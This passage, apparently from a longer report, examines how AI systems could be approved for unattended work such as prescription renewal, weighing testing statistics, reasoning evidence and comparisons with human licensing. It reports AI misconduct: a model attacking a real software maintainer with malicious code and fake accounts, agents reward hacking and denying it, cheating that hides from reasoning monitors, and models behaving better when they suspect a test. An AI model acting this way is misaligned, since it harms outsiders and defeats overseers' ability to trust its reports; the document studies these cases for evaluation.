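Combining several systems does not avoid the problem. If two systems each failed once in 30,000 cases and their failures were independent, both would fail together only about once in a billion cases. But Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish independence at such low rates without the same impossible amount of testing. Systems also tend to fail on the same difficult cases. When Tunctürk and colleagues combined their three models by majority vote, the vote failed once in 90 runs, while GPT-5-mini alone never failed.

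### Starting with a belief

Nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it. Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine limited prior evidence with test results, while assuming the worst about everything the prior evidence leaves open. Suppose engineers have grounds for a belief, with probability θ, that a car is at least 100 times as safe as human drivers. In the worst case, if they are wrong, the car is only just more dangerous than people, which makes the fault hardest to detect. For 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as people, Zhao and colleagues' method then requires:

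death-free miles = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (h − g)

Here h is the human death rate per mile, g is one hundredth of it, and 19 is the odds (19 to 1) equivalent to a 95% probability. The required test distance is 476 million miles if θ is 10%, but 69 million if θ is 90%, which is a quarter of RAND's figure. Because a prior belief of 90% reduces the required testing by about 200 million miles compared with RAND's figure, that belief needs strong evidence of its own.

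Under this method, with θ at 90%, a single death would raise the requirement from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. The assessor has to allow for the possibility that a good car would almost never kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that the car isn't good.

With this approach, engineers don't have to restart testing from zero after an update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are 99% sure that the new version is no more dangerous, it needs another 19 million death-free miles. If they are only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

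Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from simple safety equipment that engineers can verify separately, such as a system that stops the car. The neural networks that drive the car are much harder to verify, and so are language models. A clinic could similarly add an ordinary program that blocks any renewal for a different drug or a higher dose than the doctor prescribed. Engineers can check a short program like this far more thoroughly than a language model, but the program would not catch a renewal that had become dangerous because the patient had started another drug.

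## Should approval depend on how a system reasons and behaves?

A clinic can't test an AI system on every combination of drugs and illnesses, so some prescription renewals will be unlike anything in the test. How the system handles them depends on how it reaches its answers. If it checks each drug against the others the patient takes, it should also handle a pair that the test left out. If it has only learned that certain drug names usually go with a renewal, it could score just as well on the test but fail on the new pair.

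*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One program, whose rules people could read, had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. Sending them home instead could have killed them. The most accurate program was a neural network with unreadable rules. The researchers feared that it had learned the same pattern, so they rejected it and chose a less accurate model that they could inspect. More test cases from the same records would not have exposed the fault, because the asthma patients in those cases had also had intensive care.

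The opposing view is that only outcomes matter, since a patient who gets the right dose is no worse off if the system chose it for an odd reason. Regulators approve drugs on this principle. Lithium has been a standard treatment for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. Driving examiners likewise assess what a learner does without examining the thinking behind it. Reasoning is also harder to measure than results, so approval decisions that rely on it may be less reliable.

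A trial under real conditions would also have revealed the asthma problem, but only by endangering patients. Evidence about reasoning is therefore most valuable where outcomes are rare or too dangerous to measure. Examiners need this evidence less when they assess people. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers can assume adult candidates share basic abilities, such as perceiving what is in front of them. An AI system can know more facts than any person and still lack an ability that almost every adult has.

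### Changed details and longer puzzles

Researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly, so they often change a problem in a way that shouldn't matter to anyone who understands it. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics in *GSM-Symbolic*. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Irrelevant details like this reduced the accuracy of every model in the study, by up to 65%. The models date from 2024, but the test still makes sense for a system used in a clinic, because patients mention many things that don't affect what they should be prescribed.

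Another method is to make a puzzle longer without changing its rules. Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, used four puzzles of this kind. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. For N disks, the shortest solution takes:

moves = 2ᴺ − 1

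"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer, with similar models that answer directly. It tested them on puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 1,023 with ten. On small puzzles, the direct models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less, even though they had tokens to spare. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

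*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply by Alex Lawsen that credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, attributed the collapse to flaws in the test, though many readers had taken it as proof that the models had never really been reasoning. Some river-crossing puzzles were impossible because the boat was too small for the number of travelers, yet models scored zero for failing to solve them. Other solutions were too long to write down. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, and at ten tokens a move that is about 330,000 tokens, five times what the models could produce. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, models solved the 15-disk puzzle. The reply concluded that the tests could not distinguish the ability to reason from the ability to write out every step.

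Output limits can't explain the whole collapse, because accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had already fallen to almost nothing at about ten disks, which would need only some 10,000 tokens at the same rate. Occasional errors might explain part of it. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, will finish eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time, and 15 disks practically never.

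People make such slips too. Few could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, and nobody would conclude that they can't reason. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, accepted this in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (2025), but answered that people build machines to do what people can't do reliably. He added that eight disks take only 255 moves, well within the output limits, and that ordinary programs have solved the puzzle for decades. This is a good argument about readiness, because an employer who needs a 1,000-step job done needs every step to be correct, whatever causes the errors. It is a weaker argument that the models weren't reasoning at all, since it would apply to people as well.

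Later systems have gone far beyond the point of collapse. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that their system had completed the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a small model that answers directly, gave it one move at a time and took a vote among repeated answers. GPT-6 Astra's nearly perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath problems also makes it hard to claim that language models cannot follow a long argument. The collapse was specific to particular models working in a particular way. A buyer who needs a system for long jobs should therefore test the whole system, including any voting or splitting of tasks, on jobs as long as those it will be given.

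### Matching abilities to tasks

A puzzle result is hard to apply to other work because nobody knows which of the puzzle's demands that work shares. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) proposed describing all tasks in the same terms, using 18 scales. *Scales++* (2025), which builds on this method, lists logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowing what one doesn't know as examples. A language model follows written rubrics to rate each test item from 0 to 5 on every scale. Comparing a system's ability profile with a new task's ratings gives a forecast of the system's performance on that task.

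Prunty and colleagues' workplace profiles are an adaptation of this method. On their scales, level 1 is a demand that most adults could meet, and level 5 is one that only a small minority could. Leaving out a constant, their model is:

margin = ability − demand

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−combined margin))

The predicted chance of success depends on how the formula combines the margins. Suppose a system's drug knowledge exceeds what a prescription task demands by 2, but its memory for what the patient said earlier falls short by 1, giving margins of +2 and −1. If strengths can make up for weaknesses, the combined margin is the average, 0.5, and the chance of success is 62%. If the weakest ability sets the limit, the combined margin is −1 and the chance is 27%. The formula can also be set anywhere between the two. For clinical work the lower figure seems the safer assumption, because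 knowing more pharmacology doesn't help if the system has lost track of the patient's allergy.

Zhou and colleagues claim high predictive power for individual items, including items from tasks and benchmarks that the forecasting model has not seen. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reported about 88% accuracy for forecasts of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is less impressive if the models usually succeed, because always predicting success for a model that gets 80% of items right would be 80% accurate. A forecast that is wrong in about one case in eight is also too unreliable for deciding which patients a system may handle alone.

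There is even less evidence that profiles can forecast success at real jobs. Prunty and colleagues validated their method on synthetic agents whose abilities they already knew, which shows that it can recover a profile from test results but not that it can predict performance at work. None of the 19,535 items in their battery reached level 5 on any ability, and they dropped two abilities because the ratings from the two language models didn't match. A system that renews prescriptions unattended would need both of the dropped abilities, which were attention (including the ability to ignore distractions) and remembering to do something later.

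A buyer can still use a profile to decide where to test. If a system's memory looks weak, for example, a clinic should try it on patients with long histories before simple cases.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Reasoning models seem to offer more direct evidence of how a system reasons than puzzles or profiles do, because they write out their steps in ordinary language. A reviewer can read that a system ignored a drug interaction or planned to skip a check, even when its final answer looks fine.

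Written reasoning is another output, and training can change it without changing the behavior behind it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalized it when a second model found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model largely stopped stating plans to cheat, but it kept cheating. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model's behavior had greatly improved. Baker and colleagues advise developers against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

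An admission in a model's written reasoning is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. If a model writes that it will skip a safety check and then skips it, the reviewer has learned something important. If it writes nothing of the kind, that may be because its developer trained it to produce acceptable-looking reasoning. Buyers can't find that out by reading the output, so a regulator that wants to use written reasoning as evidence would have to ask developers how they trained the model.

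### Answers and actions

An approver could also ask a system what it would do in a difficult situation. An incident in July 2026 made it possible to compare one model's answers with its actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left its internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

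Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run with simulated tools, so that nothing the model did could reach the internet. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

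After about four additions, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. When left to continue, it still attacked just as often as before, including in every run with all 16 additions. An explicit instruction not to attack made far more difference, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be as high as 31%.

Most of the other models in the replay also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

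The written reasoning gave little warning. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by concluding, on bad evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though human programmers routinely use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

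Such arguments can mislead a monitor that reads the reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a similar incident at Anthropic, whose own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because the reasoning made its actions look acceptable. An approver should give a system little credit for answering questions about conduct correctly, because only a test in which it has to act can show what it does. Wrong answers would still be a good reason to reject it.

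### Models that suspect a test

Behavioral tests also have a weakness, because a model may act differently if it suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Three newer Claude models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0% to 1% of runs.

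The improvement within the Claude family may be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested on its conduct in only 2% of runs, while the more recent Claude models did so much more often. Their better behavior could come from better training or from recognizing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to training.

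Newer models can also behave worse than older ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. In 89% of its runs, Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overestimate how often it would attack a real target. But Astra was still breaking the limits of its task, and models can be wrong about what is simulated, as Mythos 5 was when it called a real person simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model has noted that it is in a simulation.

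A score of zero also doesn't show why a model behaved well. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 delivered malicious code, but GPT-5.5's reasoning usually cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. A deployer could therefore expect GPT-5.5 to behave worse if the obstacles disappeared. The models' other actions support this expectation. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks in these exercises, while Opus 5.5 never did. In the replay of the July incident, GPT-5.5 often attacked and Opus 5.5 did not.

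### A limit on cheating

Cheating on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking, is easier to measure than attacks on outsiders and matters to more buyers. An agent cheats when it satisfies the check on a task without doing what the task was for. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

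The cheating rates range from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Models from the same developer can differ considerably. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released within a week of it, cheated in 18.6%.

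There is a good case for requiring a low rate of cheating before approving a system for unattended work. Cheating casts doubt on the other evidence, because a system that games its checks may also have cheated to earn its competence scores. It may also be a sign of more serious misbehavior later. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the view that such a model will cause bigger problems when more is at stake. Anthropic research from August 2026, summarized by InternetUA, supports this to some extent, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

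A single pass mark would be hard to defend, though. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that an agent cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, and a company whose work resembles that one scenario should then expect a rate closer to 20%. Even if the cheating were spread evenly, an agent that handled 1,000 similar tasks a month would cheat about eight times. The rate also covers only one kind of misconduct. Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code in AISI's simulations but cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs.

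Agents that work together may cheat far more than the same agents do alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that plans to run a team of agents therefore needs to measure how often they cheat when working together.

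Any published limit would also give developers a reason to train models to pass the test. The OpenAI experiment suggests that such training could hide cheating without stopping it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which helps, but someone still has to recognize cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an earlier AISI test cheated on hacking tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

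*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable opportunities to cheat into its tasks, so it doesn't have to rely on the model's own account or a reviewer's judgment, both of which can be wrong. A buyer could do the same with its own work. For example, a clinic might leave a way to mark a drug-interaction check as complete without running it, and then count how often the system used it.

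## Why are people trusted despite imperfect test scores?

Few clinics would secretly test whether a newly hired doctor skips drug-interaction checks, or require the doctor to write 3,000 prescriptions in a row without a mistake. Most would not mind much if the doctor had answered some exam questions wrong. Some people who build or use AI think it is a double standard to hold AI systems to such tests.

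Miessler (2025), in *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*, argues that people share the failings critics find in AI. A security expert who assessed the same system ten times over a few months would produce very different results, just as a model gives different answers to the same question. People also make things up as they go along, since in the middle of a sentence they usually can't say how it will end.

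Srinivasan's *Human Mirror Test* proposes testing an objection to AI by replacing "AI" with "humans" and dropping the objection if the result is absurd. For example, someone who says that AI has no place in hiring because it is biased would have to say the same of human recruiters, and almost nobody would.

The full argument from human fallibility runs as follows:

1. Surgeons, pilots and drivers do work in which a mistake can kill.
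2. They qualify with imperfect test scores and go on making mistakes throughout their careers.
3. Society is nevertheless right to trust them.
4. So trust in people does not rest on their scores.
5. AI systems deserve the same treatment as people.
6. So nobody should refuse an AI system because its scores are imperfect.

Step 4 is a conclusion about people, and step 6 is one about AI. Step 4 is slightly too strong, because a learner who fails the driving test may not drive alone. The first three steps show only that trust doesn't require a near-perfect score and that much of it depends on something besides the score. Step 4 is true if it is limited to those two claims.

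But it doesn't lead to step 6. If something other than a score justifies trusting a surgeon, an AI system needs that too, or a good substitute. A hospital that finds neither has a reason to refuse the system, whatever its score. It may also reasonably require a higher score from the system than from a person. Similarly, a bank may accept a small deposit from a customer it has known for 20 years but demand a large one from a stranger, because the deposit is the only security the stranger can offer.

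Srinivasan's procedure gives the same result. It replaces "system" with "person" in the objection "nobody has watched this system do the job, so it should not work alone." Hospitals already apply the resulting rule to people, so the objection to the AI system stands. Srinivasan would probably agree, having pointed out that society manages human failings with committees, specialized training and tests. The essay recommends similar arrangements for AI, including human checks on a model that is right only 90% of the time.

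### What surrounds a human test

The UK driving test is strict even though it tolerates some errors. A candidate can pass with up to 15 driving faults but fails for a single serious or dangerous one, according to *Driving test faults and your result*, the government's guide for learners. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) explains the difference to examiners in its *Guide to assessment and marking*, using the example of pulling out at a junction. If a candidate looks first but misjudges the distance of an approaching car, which then has to slow down, that can be a driving fault. Pulling out without looking properly is a serious fault, because another car might have been there. If the examiner has to step in to prevent a collision, the fault is dangerous.

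Examiners also look for patterns. A candidate who forgets the mirrors once may get a driving fault, but one who habitually forgets them can fail for that alone.

Passing a driving test depends on how serious a candidate's faults are, as well as how many there are. If an examiner counted 1,000 separate actions in a drive, a candidate with 15 harmless faults would score 98.5% and pass, while one whose only fault was a dangerous turn would score 99.9% and fail. Anyone who cites the driving test to defend an AI system's 98.5% therefore has to show what errors made up the other 1.5%.

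New drivers may drive alone as soon as they pass the driving test, so society does rely heavily on one test here. But that test is a sample of real driving, on public roads in traffic. New drivers have also passed a theory test and an eyesight check, and must have insurance.

Doctors have to show much more after their exams. *First year of the Foundation Programme (F1)*, from the General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors in the UK, says that new graduates work under provisional registration while they show that they can meet a set of required outcomes. The UK Foundation Programme's *Timeline for F1 completion* requires 12 months in an approved training program. Doctors can apply for full registration only after that, and the program's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says they need it to work unsupervised in the National Health Service. A second foundation year follows, and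 specialist training takes several years more.

The checks continue for as long as the doctor practices. According to the GMC's *What is revalidation?*, a specially trained colleague reviews each doctor's work every year, and every five years the GMC decides whether the doctor keeps the licence. The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) tells its members to reflect every year on complaints and serious incidents, and to collect formal feedback from patients and colleagues at least once every five years. Doctors must also report serious concerns about one another without waiting for the next review.

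US airline pilots must gain flying experience before they start the job. The Federal Aviation Administration rule *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) requires even first officers to hold a certificate for which pilots must normally be at least 23 and have 1,500 hours of flying, although some can qualify with fewer hours. First officers also need a separate rating for the type of aircraft they will fly.

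Airline captains then face repeated checks. Under the federal rule that LegalFix reproduces in *Proficiency checks*, captains must have passed a proficiency check in the type of aircraft they fly within the past 12 months, and completed either another check or an approved simulator course within the past six. *Line checks*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires a yearly flight over a typical part of the airline's routes, during which a check pilot assesses the captain's work. *Pilot qualification*, in the eCFR, an online edition of the federal regulations updated to July 2026, requires pilots to have flying experience within the preceding 90 days.

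People who do dangerous work badly also risk dismissal, disgrace, fines and imprisonment (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*). The threat encourages care, and revoking licences removes some of the people whom the exam should have stopped. Practising doctors and pilots are therefore a more select group than all those who passed the exam.

An imperfect licensing exam is acceptable because it is one filter among several. If it passes a weak candidate, a supervisor, a check pilot or a complaint may reveal the mistake, and meanwhile only that person's patients or passengers are at risk. Zerilli and colleagues distinguish accreditation, which shows that a decision-maker has the right qualifications, from performance auditing, which checks whether the work is good. They want both for sensitive work such as medical screening, whether people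 or machines do it, and a benchmark score is at most a form of accreditation.

### What else a person who passes can do

The same score can also mean more when a person earns it. Examiners don't test everything a doctor needs. They never check whether a candidate notices that a patient has misheard a question, for example, because almost everyone who can pass a medical exam can do that too. We know from centuries of experience with human candidates that people who have the tested abilities tend to have the untested ones as well.

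In this made-up example, a model has a better exam score than a graduate but is much less likely to be ready. Suppose the graduate's result makes it 95% certain that the graduate knows the drugs, and 98% of people who know the drugs also notice when a patient is confused. The chance that the graduate has both abilities is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%. The model's higher score might make it 99% certain that the model knows the drugs. But if only half of the models with that knowledge notice confusion, the chance that it has both abilities is 0.99 × 0.5, or just under 50%.

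The 50% figure is invented, but AI systems do combine strengths and weaknesses in ways nobody would expect from experience with human mathematicians or programmers. GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems but fails most freelance projects, and the models tested on HiL-Bench did far worse when they had to ask for missing information.

Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, attributes the difference in trust to how human and artificial minds come about. Nobody fully understands how people reach decisions, but the underlying processes evolved slowly in similar environments and are much the same in everyone. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. Hill adds that nobody should entrust decisions to new kinds of humans either, if they were as varied and changeable as AI systems and might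 care as little about other people. On this view, there is no double standard, because people and AI are both judged on how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are, and AI does worse for now.

Hill's example of an AI that turns the universe into paper clips is weak evidence because it is a thought experiment. Hill also gives a more practical example, which is that employers and courts know the usual forms of human prejudice and can look for them, whereas an AI system may discriminate in a way nobody has seen before. But people's similarity to one another isn't always an advantage, because they share many biases, and a shared bias is hard for them to notice.

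Experience could eventually make AI scores easier to interpret. If hospitals followed hundreds of models from testing through clinical use, they would learn which scores predict good work. But developers replace their models within months, and what hospitals learn about one generation may not hold for the next.

### One fatal error in 10 billion decisions

The argument from human fallibility also assumes that people are fairly unreliable. Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, argues that where it matters most they are extraordinarily reliable. The US has about one traffic death per 100 million miles, and Vance supposes that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile:

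decisions per death = 100 million × 100 = 10 billion

On this estimate, drivers avoid a fatal error in 99.99999999% of their decisions (the post prints one nine too many). Similar reasoning gives airline pilots about one fatal error per billion chances. For cosmetic surgeons, Vance starts from one death per 300,000 operations and assumes 200 chances to kill the patient in each, which gives one fatal error per 60 million chances.

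For comparison, the best models of the time misread about one handwritten digit in 1,000 on a standard test. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had cut the failure rate of its text generator to about 3 in 100,000, which is still 300,000 times the estimate for drivers. Vance concluded that benchmarks measure average performance, while a job like driving requires a machine to match people's worst-case performance.

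The post's claims about AI date from 2022, when GPT-3 was a leading language model and self-driving cars seemed unlikely ever to leave testing. Driverless taxis now carry passengers, and language models are far better. The post's estimates for people don't depend on this progress. If they are right, an exam score greatly understates how dependable a good driver or surgeon is, because most mistakes that lose marks would not kill anyone.

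Readers of the post objected that the number of decisions is a guess, and that the result changes with it. At one decision per mile, the answer would be one fatal error in 100 million, and at 10,000 per mile it would be one in a trillion. A commenter also pointed out that drivers can correct most bad decisions with another decision. If drivers made a mistake once in every 1,000 decisions, or every ten miles, the death rate would be the same as long as only one mistake in 10 million proved fatal. Vance's figure is therefore consistent with both nearly flawless drivers and careless ones who usually recover in time. Another commenter remembered reading, without giving a source, that pilots make an error about every six minutes but have time to notice and correct it.

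Much of people's safety record comes from their surroundings. Engineers have spent a century making roads and cars more tolerant of drivers' mistakes. One commenter described tests in which drivers steered more precisely with a joystick than with a wheel but crashed more often, because a small slip of the hand could produce an extreme turn. Surgery is far less deadly than it used to be, and much of the improvement comes from better tools, procedures and training. Commenters also noted that people design jobs around what people can do. If nobody could drive safely at 70 miles per hour, people would not build roads for that speed.

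One reply to these objections was that it doesn't matter where the reliability comes from. If people are safer within the existing arrangements and AI systems can't use them, people should keep the job. The reply is right about existing arrangements, and it explains why putting an AI system into an unchanged human job is risky. A pharmacist knows to look for a misplaced decimal point because doctors have always made that mistake, but has no reason to look for an error that no doctor has ever made. A hospital could reduce this risk by building new arrangements around the errors that AI systems make.

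Catching errors in time partly depends on knowing when to be careful. A commenter argued that people avoid disasters more by slowing down when they see something they don't understand than by seeing accurately. A digit-reading program, the commenter said, could do the same by refusing to classify the most confusing 0.2% of digits. Another commenter doubted that networks could recognize the confusing cases outside simple tasks. The reliability tests by Rabanser and colleagues partly support this doubt, because most models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which tasks they had failed.

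Vance's figures also leave out deliberate harm. The estimate for firearms, one accidental death per 20 million shots, excludes murder and suicide, and a commenter objected that those victims died too. The reply was that murder is more like an AI system with bad goals than one that makes errors. Someone approving an AI agent has to consider both bad goals and errors, since Claude Mythos 5 deliberately attacked a software project in July 2026.

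### Copies that fail together

Even if an AI system made as many mistakes as a doctor, its mistakes could be distributed very differently. Many copies of one system can make the same error because they share the same flaw, which is called correlated failure.

Suppose 10,000 clinics each employ one doctor, and each doctor has a 1% chance of misunderstanding how a certain drug works. If the misunderstandings are independent, the number of affected clinics will average about 100 and almost always fall between 70 and 130. If the clinics instead all use one AI model with the same 1% chance of misunderstanding the drug, the average is still 100, but there is a 99% chance that no clinic is affected and a 1% chance that patients at all 10,000 are endangered at once.

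A health service can absorb a problem that affects 100 clinics much more easily than one that affects 10,000. The larger problem may also take longer to notice, because an AI system's odd habit doesn't stand out when every clinic's system shares it, as one doctor's habit would among colleagues. Asking a second copy of the model for its opinion won't help either, because it has the same habit.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, discuss the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. Software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on a single sensor. When that sensor failed and sent a false reading, the software pushed the nose down. A pilot who misjudges an aircraft's angle endangers one flight, but this flaw was in every aircraft with the same design, and a faulty sensor could trigger it in any of them.

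Doctors learn from the same textbooks, so a whole profession can share a mistake too. Shared design also has an advantage, because a developer who finds a flaw can correct every copy of an AI system, while a medical school can't retrain 10,000 doctors overnight. Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that operators can watch a computer constantly and reprogram it at the first sign of misbehavior, which would be intolerable treatment for a person. This control helps only if someone notices the flaw and the correction doesn't introduce another one in every copy.

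### Is a different standard unfair?

Philosophers have debated double standards for AI mainly over transparency, or how well anyone can find out why a decision was made. Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer may favor a well-dressed applicant without realizing it, then give a respectable financial reason. Judges also give reasons, but nobody can see how they weighed the evidence, and higher courts rarely overturn their views on whether a witness was credible. Since society accepts such explanations from people, Zerilli and colleagues think it should accept similar ones from AI, such as a list of the factors that counted for and against an applicant. Demanding a full account of how a system works internally could keep useful systems out of the fields that need them most.

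Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that people are more responsible for what they design than for what other people decide. Engineers choose how an algorithm works and can often inspect and alter it, whereas nobody chose how a judge's brain is wired or can easily change it. After the Lion Air crash, investigators needed to know that the design depended on one sensor, because engineers could have designed it differently. Saying that the software "believed" the aircraft was climbing would explain very little. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive examination.

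This is a good case for examining AI systems more closely than people, but not yet for requiring them to make fewer errors. In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) say that the debate should extend to accuracy, fairness and trustworthiness. They address only accuracy, and argue that a medical AI system can sometimes be the right choice even if it is less accurate than the available doctors.

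Their main example concerns sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Doctors assess 100 patients and are right about 90, with five false alarms and five missed cases. Fifteen patients die, five because the doctors missed their sepsis and ten because the diagnosis came too late. An AI system is right about only 80, with ten false alarms and ten missed cases, but it diagnoses patients hours earlier. Everyone it correctly diagnoses survives, so at most ten patients die. The extra false alarms do little harm because the treatment, antibiotics and fluids, is fairly safe for an individual patient.

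The other reason is that a cheaper system frees money that a hospital could use to save more lives elsewhere. Mainz and colleagues admit that this depends on where the money goes. Many people would object to missing a few more stomach cancers so that a large number of broken ankles could be treated slightly better, even if the total benefit were greater.

The sepsis example is convincing, but it doesn't really lower the standard for AI. The hospital judges AI and humans alike by how many patients survive, and finds that accuracy is a poor measure of this. A human team that made the same errors but diagnosed sepsis hours earlier would deserve the same preference. The example supports step 4 of the argument from human fallibility by showing again how little a score may reveal, but it gives no reason to approve a system whose effect on survival is unknown.

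Zerilli and colleagues are unconvinced by another possible reason for treating AI differently, which is that one algorithm can decide about millions of people. A supreme court's ruling also binds everyone in the country, and they argue that higher stakes call for a stricter standard for people and machines alike. They don't apply this principle to approval, but it implies that a medical regulator should demand stronger evidence to approve a model for 10,000 clinics than to license one doctor, because far more patients are at risk. A model for use in one clinic would need less evidence, so the stricter demand isn't prejudice against machines.

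An algorithm can't fear dismissal or prison, which some people take as a reason to hold it to a higher standard. Zerilli and colleagues answered that people need such threats only because their motives can lead them astray, whereas nothing can tempt a machine to behave badly. That was a fair description of a program that scored loan applications in 2018. It doesn't fit agents that developers train by rewarding results, since some of the agents in Gray Swan's tests cheated in most of their runs. Rewards in training can lead a model to behave badly, much as a bonus can tempt a banker, and the threat of dismissal can't deter the model.

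Besides deterring people, however, punishment removes dangerous people from the job and often compensates their victims. Both are possible with AI if someone has the power to withdraw the system and a company is liable for the damage. The AI's lack of fear then matters less than whether its owner would lose something if it caused harm.

Consent doesn't justify a general difference in standards between people and AI systems either. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with newly qualified drivers. A public authority accepted that risk for them, under rules that voters can change, and it could do the same for driverless cars. Patients can choose to see a doctor but may not know that software renewed their prescription, which is a strong reason to tell them. Lack of consent is a better objection to how Utah's prescription pilot began, since the state's medical licensing board learned of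 it only after the system was live.

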